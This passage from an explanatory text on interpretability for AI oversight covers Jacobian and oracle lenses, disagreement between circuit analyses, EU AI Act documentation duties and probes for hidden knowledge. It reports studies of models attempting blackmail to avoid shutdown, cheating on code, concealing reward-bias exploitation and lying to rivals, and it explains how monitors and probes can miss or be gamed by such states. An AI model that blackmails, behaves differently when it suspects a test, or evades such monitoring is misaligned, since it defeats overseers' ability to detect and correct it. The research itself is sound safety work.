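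Unlike a probe, the Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples, and it measures a state's effect on the output rather than a correlation. This matters when the model has to work through intermediate steps to reach an answer. An older method, the *tuned lens*, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output. On a prompt that the model had to answer by way of Mars and its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

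### A small part of the activations

There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough token directions can produce any activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of vectors that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few token directions, usually up to 25. In a typical case, adding more than about 25 directions improved the reconstruction of an activation vector no more than adding random ones.

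The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions explained. The readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they showed topics and intermediate results, and in the last few layers they switched to the token the model was about to output.

### Swapping one thought for another

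In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared strongly in the readout just before the answer. When they replaced the activations' component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers acknowledge that some of this success is built in, because they chose the directions for their effect on output. In a harder test, the model must derive its answer from the swapped concept. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and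 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model used the concept to find the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply overlaps with the direction for "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly. In causal tests with trained alignment maps, the maps can learn the right answers from the swaps themselves. The swaps here avoid that weakness because Gurnee and colleagues computed the lens from general text, without reference to these tasks.

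To find out whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activations, they built representations of concepts without using the lens and split each one in two. In the naming task, the J-space part held only 6–7% of a typical representation's variance. In the two-step questions, it held roughly 10–15%. They then swapped each part separately:

| Swap succeeds when | J-space part | Everything else | Everything else, with the J-space held fixed |
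|---|---|---|---|
| The new item is among the model's top five answers | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| The answer to a two-step question changes to match | 61% | 28% | 6% |

For the last column, they kept the relevant token directions at their original values while swapping the rest. Most of the remaining effect disappeared, which suggests later layers had been using the rest to put the new concept back into the J-space.

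Instructions could also change what the J-space contained. A prompt told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. The readout showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers, but the model output only the sentence. A topic appeared in the J-space most often when the model was told to concentrate on it, less often when it was told to ignore it, and least often when it was given no instruction.

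The same state could serve several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Swaps worked less reliably across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the J-space, especially numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't find.

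### What the network does without it

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal representations. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task, so its presence didn't show that the model was using it for that task.

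In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the length of each line. No numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. A word's absence from the readout is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the information.

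They also removed the ten strongest token directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a passage. Performance on mathematical problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate steps internally.

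Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic", but they cannot predict which tasks those will be, which is a serious gap for an overseer. The vault's predictor uses information about tampering to predict footage, the only task it was trained on. By analogy with line breaks and Spanish prose, that information might never enter a J-space. If the predictor could also answer questions, an overseer might bring the information into the J-space by asking about the camera, as happened with the question about line length. Nobody has tested this on a fact that people cannot check.

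### How outside researchers judged it

Anthropic invited several researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of the workspace theory, find many parallels with the brain, including limited capacity and wide connections to other processes. But they expect the brain's workspace to depend on particular neurons with long-range connections, while the J-space is a set of directions through the same units that carry everything else. They also note that 25 active concepts would be far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory.

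Further tests suggest that the 25 tokens represent fewer than 25 ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the J-space after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read.

The philosophers and consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that the experiments are strong evidence of a privileged *set* of states, but they are less sure that these states form a unified system. Arithmetic and creative writing, for instance, might draw on different members of the set through unrelated mechanisms. The token directions could have wide influence partly because the lens selects directions with large effects. They also doubt that the model's own units match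 its vocabulary. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may be separate tokens for one concept, and "sheepdog" may have no token of its own.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but doesn't consider the Jacobian lens the canonical way to reach it. On some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the evidence for a separate reasoning step was weaker there than in Claude.

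These assessments support a claim about a region of activation space more than one about its parts. States near the J-space seem to have a special role in reasoning and report, and another company has replicated the finding, which makes it less likely to be peculiar to Claude. But the list of directions comes from the vocabulary, and a different method might divide the same region into better units. Gurnee and colleagues found a sign of this in some layers, where the next part of the network amplified certain sparse autoencoder latents even more strongly than the token directions.

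### Reading the labels

The J-space is attractive to an overseer because it is small, its directions are labeled with words, and swapping experiments have shown that many of them affect what the model does. Reading it also takes little compute, because the average Jacobian has to be computed only once per model.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the readout to a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, finds out that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. The readout included "leverage" and "threat" before the model had written anything. It also included "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the directions for those last two words and similar ones, the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. An overseer who had seen only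 the original behaviour would have overestimated how safe the model was.

However, a readable label can be ambiguous. In the blackmail test, "fake" seems to have referred to the scenario. In another audit it appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 was reading search results that the auditor had invented, and in a third when Opus 4.6 was about to insert a made-up bug into code and present it as a discovery. An overseer who saw only the word could not tell whether the system was deceiving someone, had recognised a deception or was reacting to a test. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together. The word's several meanings also make the blackmail result harder to interpret, because removing "fake" may have removed more than the recognition of a test.

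The readout is also an unreliable record of the input. After the model read the single word "shark", its J-space contained "whale" and "submarine", neither of which was in the text.

Similar caution applies to readouts that look like evidence of bad intentions. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, the readout contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which were almost absent from a normal model's readout. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, interprets these words as a sign of a malicious goal. But they also appeared in the readout of an earlier version, which had learned from documents describing how to cheat but had not yet been trained by trial and error on coding tasks. The words may reflect what the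 model had read about as much as what it was aiming to do. Such a readout would be a good reason to investigate a model, but not enough to establish its goal.

### States a system would not put into words

Although the lens is based on verbalisation, it can find a state that the model doesn't verbalise in the present text, because it measures what that state would lead the model to output on average across many texts. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that had been trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score its answers, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's readouts even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in those of a comparison model.

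They found something similar when they began Sonnet 4.5's answer with an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" was prominent in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the option without objecting.

The lens is much less suited to states that the system would not put into words in any context. In the example with two numbers, the second number strongly affected the score for "spider" in two of the three prompts, but the effects cancelled and the lens missed it. A state could also guide the model's actions without making any single word more likely. If training broke the link between a state and its usual word in every context, not only in conversations with users, the state would lose its label even if it still affected behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, and that a plan might have no one-token name.

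The vault poses a further difficulty that their experiments don't address. A language model learns the word "tampering" from people, who use it for tampering they know about. A direction defined by its effect on that word could therefore track what people would *call* tampering, much as the human simulator does. One readout is some evidence against this. When the model was given only the letters of a protein's sequence, the lens showed what the protein does, which few readers could work out. But biologists already knew the answer and had written about it, so the example doesn't show that the labels remain accurate for things people don't yet know.

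Training can also change the lens's readouts. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the readouts even without an interruption, and the model's average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. This is good evidence that what a model is disposed to say and how it acts depend on some of the same states. Developers who train a system to describe itself differently may therefore change the states an overseer reads, so readings from before and after the training may not be comparable.

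### Descriptions in whole sentences

To get whole statements instead of a list of words, some researchers train models to describe activations in ordinary language. Some of these models answer questions about an activation vector. A *natural language autoencoder* pairs a model that writes a description of the vector with a second model that tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the vector.

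But the text can be false, because two models trained together can develop a private code. For example, the first model might mention a red door whenever a certain pattern is present, and the second might learn to rebuild the pattern from those words. The reconstruction would be accurate, but the overseer would read about a door unrelated to the case.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to prevent this with what they call the *oracle lens*. They first trained a model to turn phrases into directions, using contexts in which those phrases were likely to come next. They then froze that model and trained a second one to propose phrases whose directions, added together, would reconstruct an activation vector. Because the first model was frozen, it could not adapt to a code invented by the second. The reconstruction was rougher as a result. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on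 average, after a rescaling that gives every direction equal weight.

The oracle lens's phrases were more informative than the Jacobian lens's single tokens. At one point in the blackmail emails, the Jacobian lens could show only the fragment "black", while the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". At the timestamp of the email announcing the shutdown, the oracle lens produced a phrase about the model's own deletion. When Gurnee and colleagues let the model continue the text from such points, it produced only the expected next words, so the oracle lens was not simply predicting what came next.

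An overseer could also test such descriptions on models with a known hidden objective, or change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as the description implies. Reconstruction checks only whether a description matches the activation. If the predictor's state were wrong about the diamond, a perfect description of that state would repeat the error.

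## Whether two analysts would file the same finding

Suppose a regulator asks the company that built the vault's predictor which part of the network uses information about tampering. Two competent analysts examine the same weights with the same software. One reports that the early layers use it most, and the other reports that the late layers do. Each can cite a published paper for every setting they used. The regulator cannot tell which report to believe, so neither can serve as a record of how the system works.

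On Mason's account of physical records, a state is a record only if influences irrelevant to the fact leave it much the same. An analyst's choice between two equally defensible settings is irrelevant to how a network works. This suggests that a finding can serve an institution as a record only if competent analysts who make different defensible choices reach compatible, though not necessarily identical, statements. For example, "layer 2" is compatible with "the early layers", but "mostly the early layers" is incompatible with "mostly the late layers".

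Requiring two analysts to file the same finding tests reliability, not correctness. Both could label a direction "tampering" when it actually represents how the vault looks to a person. If they disagree, one of them may be right, but the regulator needs other evidence to know which.

Studies in other fields have found that independent teams who test the same hypothesis on the same data regularly reach conflicting conclusions, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) note in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. When they had AI systems run such analyses, changing the analyst's persona or the underlying model shifted the results, even among methodologically sound runs. A company that picks its own analyst could therefore influence the answer without any obvious misconduct.

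Recruiting many teams takes a lot of labour. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) estimates that one such study took roughly 27 person-years. A less laborious method is *multiverse analysis*, in which one researcher runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results.

### What EU law requires providers to document

Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union (broadly, the companies that put them on the market) will soon have to file statements about how those systems work. The original text of the AI Act, as given in Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation*, requires them to draw up technical documentation before a system goes on the market and keep it up to date.

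The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, restates that the documentation must show that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and must give national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance the information they need to check this. The documentation must also contain at least the items in the Act's Annex IV, though smaller companies may supply them on a simplified form.

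One of those items is "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Another is an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 also gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. These passages don't mention internal states, and a provider might be able to satisfy them by describing the system's design and training. But a provider could also file an explanation based on the network's internals.

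The documentation duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

- For the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, they apply from 2 December 2027.
- For AI systems related to products that EU product legislation already covers, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

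### Mahale's multiverse of circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether one kind of internal explanation would stay the same if a different analyst produced it. GPT-2 small was given sentences that mention two people, like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, and had to complete each with the right name. The explanations were circuits, here meaning sets of connections between the model's components. The model has 144 attention heads and 12 layers of neurons, with 32,491 connections that a circuit could include.

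To find a circuit, software estimates how much each connection contributes to the behaviour and keeps the most important ones. The analyst has seven choices to make:

- the quantity used to score the connections
- what replaces the signal on a removed connection, such as a zero or an average
- which altered prompts supply the replacement values
- how to measure whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour
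- the threshold that determines how large a circuit to keep
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which determines which prompts are sampled.

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The plan covered 18,480 combinations of these options, or *specifications*. One of the scoring options crashed, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

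A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV. Each statement gave the part of the network where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale didn't use a language model for this step because the model's own variability would have been mixed with that of the circuits.

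Two specifications chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

### The flip rate and the filing criterion

Mahale calls the share of pairs that disagree the *flip rate*. If $N$ analysts file statements and $n_c$ of them file statement $c$, it is

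$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten analysts study the vault's predictor. Six report that it handles tampering in the early layers, three in the late layers, and one in the middle layers. The sum is $6 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 36$, and $N(N-1)$ is 90, so the flip rate is $1 - 36/90$, or 60%.

The *filing criterion* uses a simpler number, the share of analysts who gave the most common statement. A finding passes at tolerance $\alpha$ if that share is at least $1 - \alpha$. In the example the share is 60%, so the finding fails at a tolerance of 20%, which requires at least 80%. Mahale's result of 41.1% fails at all three tolerances set in advance (5%, 10% and 20%).

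A finding can pass at the loosest tolerance even when analysts often disagree. If eight of the ten analysts said "early" and two said "late", the finding would pass, but two analysts chosen at random would differ 36% of the time. The criterion as Mahale states it also requires only that the most common statement be common enough, not that the provider file it. A provider could file what the two dissenting analysts said and still pass.

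### How much of the disagreement is about size

A statement that a circuit is "sparse" will obviously conflict with one that it is "distributed" if one analyst kept ten connections and the other kept ten thousand. Mahale therefore repeated the comparison with fewer things left to vary:

| Specifications compared | What the statement covers | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| All | Layers and size | 73.2% |
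| Same measure of a circuit's success | Layers and size | 59.4% |
| All | Layers only | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | Layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | Layers only | 38.2% |

Much of the headline figure therefore comes from differences in circuit size. An analyst who keeps a few connections and one who keeps thousands may be describing the same computation in different amounts of detail, even though the two most common statements contradict each other as written, as Mahale says. The 27.1% is better evidence of real conflict, and it is still above the 20% limit that Mahale had set for the flip rate. Circuits chosen at random disagree more, which shows that the method finds something about the model.

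The 27.1% is also an average across very different circuit sizes. Circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections always gave the same statement. At smaller sizes, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed when size was kept as part of the statement, though keeping it makes little difference once the size is fixed. A provider could get perfect agreement by filing only very large circuits, but that agreement would be worthless because even a random circuit of that size includes every component of the model and so always gives the same statement.

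No single choice accounted for the disagreement. Fixing the measure of success reduced it most, and fixing the random seed lowered the flip rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A regulator who standardised only one setting would therefore not eliminate the disagreement.

Mahale's single-author study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it. More than half of the specifications produced no circuit, and these losses were uneven across measures. *Comprehensiveness*, which measures how much damage removing a circuit does, lost only 13 of its 3,960 specifications and supplied over half of those that remained. The study also counts every specification equally, whereas real analysts might favor a few popular settings and agree more often.

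### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits, also using GPT-2 and the task with two names. They found one circuit that did the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both chose the right name every time. This extends Méloux and colleagues' finding, which came from listing every explanation of tiny networks, to a pretrained language model.

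Further searches produced 20 good circuits with less and less in common. One circuit needed only three connections, and when Chen and colleagues ruled out any one of them, the search still found others that worked. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for a task and should not be called *the* mechanism.

When they removed only the first circuit, however, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This happened with 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections still in place. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when both are running. An overseer might therefore be able to disable the behaviour by removing one circuit, even though others can do the task alone.

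The search may build circuits as well as find them, because it can choose about a thousand of 32,000 connections and keeps adjusting the choice until the answers are correct. A flexible alignment map can similarly supply part of an algorithm's answers.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found circuits with different connections, but concluded that they carry out the same computation. They tested five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each model read five unrelated words and a target word, then ten more words, then the first five again, and had to output the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were, which doesn't change the task. They used four frequency ranges and a mixture, with three samples of each, which gave 15 circuits per model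 and 75 in total.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency range shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different ranges shared 36.6%. Someone who looked only at the connections might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently. Several tests counted against this:

- Connections found for only one range, when added to the core shared by all of them, improved accuracy on other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own.
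- In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' performance.
- When the researchers replaced activations from one range with activations from another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in those four models.

They also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests correctly detected two mechanisms. The tests can therefore detect large differences, though they could miss small ones or differences at particular positions in the text.

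### Whether the level of description explains the conflict

Mahale rejected the possibility that the GPT-2 circuits were also interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported that their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models, which looks like a clear contrast.

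But that figure isn't corrected for chance. Their circuits were right on about 88–96% of examples. If two circuits are each right 88% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on

$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.79$$

of the examples, and at 96% accuracy they agree on 92%. The reported agreement is therefore about what chance would produce, and the two studies may not differ on this point at all. Nor does a kappa near zero show that the mechanisms are different. Two incomplete copies of the same mechanism could make mistakes on different examples because each lacks different parts. The case for a single mechanism in the copying task rests on the other tests.

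Some of the remaining conflict comes from the level at which analysts describe a circuit. Two circuits can have different connections and still involve the same components or perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the core shared by all five conditions in two ways. Keeping only the core's own connections gave an accuracy of 12–62%, depending on the model. Keeping every outgoing connection from the components involved gave 51–99%. Two analysts could therefore report very different results for the same circuit if one tested connections and the other tested components.

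Level of detail can't fully explain the disagreement, because Mahale's statements about layers are coarse and 27.1% of pairs still differed once circuit size was fixed. Another likely cause is that many of Mahale's circuits barely do the task. Circuits of the least accurate sizes were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a method from the family Mahale used gave circuits with only 2–15% accuracy in their four larger models, while their own method gave 88–96% with the same number of connections. A regulator could require a circuit to do the task by itself, which would exclude the weakest ones. Nobody has measured how often statements would differ among the remaining circuits.

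The analysts could also disagree because the model uses several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average over all the examples and return one circuit, without checking that the model processes every example the same way. If it doesn't, analysts who used different examples could both be right. This probably wasn't the main cause in Mahale's study, since fixing the wording of the prompts removed less than one percentage point of the disagreement, but the study used only two wordings.

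### Two findings about the same neurons

Some apparent conflicts between analysts disappear once each says what they did. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The answer depended on this steady signal. An analyst who only zeroed the neurons might report that they hold the model's knowledge of capitals, but the replacement test gave no evidence that the signal contained anything about a particular city.

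Yavuz also studied questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of *The Lion King*'s main character. In three small models, copying the values of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" usually changed the preferred answer from Scar to Simba. The same method worked for most of the other questions.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. For some questions where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This happened for 3 of 10 such questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Across the three models, it happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. The samples are small, and Yavuz chose the cutoff between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing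 some of the data.

Two analysts who each found a different one of these subsets could both truthfully file "changing these neurons changes the answer". They would contradict each other only if each claimed to have found the only neurons responsible. Similarly, a provider could report what happened when it removed a set of connections, and what replaced them, without claiming that no other set would have the same effect. This claim is narrower, but another analyst can repeat the test and should get the same result.

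For broader claims, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly finds a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the components that appear in a chosen share of those circuits. Keeping what recurs can't correct an error common to every run, such as one caused by a shared setting.

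Under Mahale's proposed procedure, the provider would list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, run all the combinations, and report how many support each statement. The regulator then wouldn't have to decide which settings are correct. However, a provider could always pass by listing only settings that give the same result, so someone else would need to set or check the list. The AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lets the European Commission amend Annex IV in light of technical progress, which is one way such a requirement could become law.

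## When the correlation between state and world breaks

Analysts can agree on a reading that is no longer true. Suppose everyone who examines the vault's predictor agrees on which internal direction serves as its tampering alarm, and the alarm was right about every scene they staged. It can still fail once people rely on it, and the right precaution depends on why it fails.

The direction may have tracked the flat objects near the lens that happened to appear in every staged attack, rather than tampering itself. The overseer could have found this out beforehand by staging an attack on the camera's software.

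Alternatively, the direction may have tracked tampering until something changed. Say the owner installs an infrared camera, and the network's early layers respond differently to its footage. No test on the old footage could have revealed this, so the overseer has to test the reading again whenever the surroundings change.

Finally, if developers use the reading as a training signal, the model can learn to produce reassuring readings whether or not they are true, and earlier tests of the reading no longer apply.

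*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's Gemini models perform worse on long inputs and conversations of many turns. The probes may have learned something that only coincided with their target in short inputs, or long inputs may change the states themselves. A drop in accuracy on new data doesn't show which of these has happened.

### Honest systems and evaluation simulators

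The theorem of Friedl and colleagues concerns a system that answers questions, and it depends on a distinction between truth and honesty. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it is the answer that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. In symbols, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if, for every alternative $y'$,

$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\geq\; \Pr_A(Y = y' \mid o),$$

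where $o$ is what the system observes and $\Pr_A$ are the probabilities in its own model.

A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes follow their mistakes and make calls that are honest but false. A referee with perfect linesmen can also make an honest but false call by overruling them in the mistaken belief that they have taken bribes. In this case, the referee's model of the world is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that a system's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if it observes enough to settle the answer and has a sufficiently accurate model.

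Developers can only reward answers that some evaluator judges to be true, so trying to reward true answers may not produce an honest system. An *evaluation simulator* gives whatever answer it expects the evaluator to accept. The vault's human simulator is one example.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that learns to predict whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose there are 1,000 programs and the system can tell which of them work. The score is the number of its answers that match the engineer's labels:

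| The engineer's labels | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 30 programs that share a subtle bug | 970 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 30 programs at random | 970 | 970 |

Random mistakes by the evaluator do no harm, because nobody can predict them and the simulator's best guess about each label is still the truth. Predictable mistakes are much worse. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible is an evaluation simulator (Theorem 5.1). Making the system more capable doesn't help, because it also gets better at predicting the mistakes.

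Theorem 5.2 covers the case in which the engineer makes no mistakes during training. The argument has five steps:

1. Consider two goals a system might have: to give the true answer, and to give the evaluator's answer.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so both goals favour the same answers there.
3. A system with the second goal therefore gets full marks.
4. If the training procedure could produce any system that gets full marks, it could produce this one.
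5. Outside training, the evaluator is wrong about some cases, such as code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. In those cases the system gives the evaluator's answer.

### How far the theorem reaches

The fourth step limits what follows, because Friedl and colleagues assume a training procedure that, as far as the developers know, doesn't favour any of the systems that get full marks over the others. They prove that such a procedure *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but they don't estimate how often it would. Real training procedures favour some solutions over others, so training might rarely produce a simulator if simulating an engineer were harder than checking code, and might produce one nearly every time if it were easier.

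The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system share the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. A predictor that tracked what occupies each point in space but had no variable for the diamond would violate this assumption. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be when a question corresponds to nothing in the system's model. Dropping the assumption would probably make the problem harder. Theorem 5.1 also requires that the system's answers don't alter the facts on which its reward depends, which excludes many systems whose advice people act on.

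Most importantly for an overseer, the result covers training that depends only on behaviour. A developer who can examine internal states has grounds to reject a system that gets full marks in the wrong way. In the coding example, an honest system's answer would depend on a state that tracks whether the program works, while a simulator's answer would depend on a state that tracks what the engineer would notice. The two systems give the same answers on every training program, but intervening on these states could show which one determines a system's answer. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide training feedback, but leave this to future work.

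To do this, the developer must already know what each state represents. If all the facts about a state fit "faulty" and "faulty in a way an engineer would notice" equally well, its content is indeterminate, and inspecting it more closely cannot help. The developer could still test the state on programs where the two descriptions predict different activations, but someone has to know the right answers for those programs, as with the disputed statements about popular belief.

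### A probe with the same ambiguity

A probe trained only on labelled cases can inherit the ambiguity that the theorem describes. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which a language model knows a secret number, 0 or 1. It should report the number truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite:

| Secret number | Listener | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
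| 0 | ally | 0 |
| 1 | ally | 1 |
| 0 | rival | 1 |
| 1 | rival | 0 |

If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the labels for "secret number" and "prescribed answer" are identical, so the probe could track either one. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

Researchers usually score such probes by their *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranks every pair backwards. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the secret number, so the probe's score for the prescribed answer and its score for the secret number add up to 1.

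Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test. The probe trained on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 for the secret number at the model's final layer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. An overseer therefore could not conclude from the first probe's low score alone that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

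The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the secret number, so the probe may have detected a retained copy of the input rather than anything like a belief.

Aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B differed only in their training settings. Probes trained on allies scored 0.056 on the version that lied to rivals every time, and 0.815 on the version that gave rivals the same answer whatever the number was. Jayabahu could not find a general rule, though, and the hypothesis that more deceptive models would have lower scores failed across the full set of models.

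Retraining a probe can also make a model seem to have changed. Jayabahu gave Llama 14 differently worded instructions and, for each wording, trained a new probe on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, these probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000. A fixed probe, trained on another wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the new probe and the fixed one were both perfect on held-out conversations with allies, yet scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rivals. An overseer who retrains a probe after every update should therefore also run the old one, since a difference between two new probes may come from the probes rather than the model.

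### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can test a probe properly only when they know the fact that the model's answer conceals. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if the sum's first digit is one too high. In all, they trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

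They then trained probes on Alice's answers and tested them on Bob's questions. As in Jayabahu's game, the training labels could mean either "the correct answer" or "what the model will output". Here the probes mostly followed the correct answer. On harder questions than any in their training, the best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to match Bob's errors scored 0.53 for the truth, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best type therefore recovered

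$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

of the gap, or 75% before rounding. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%.

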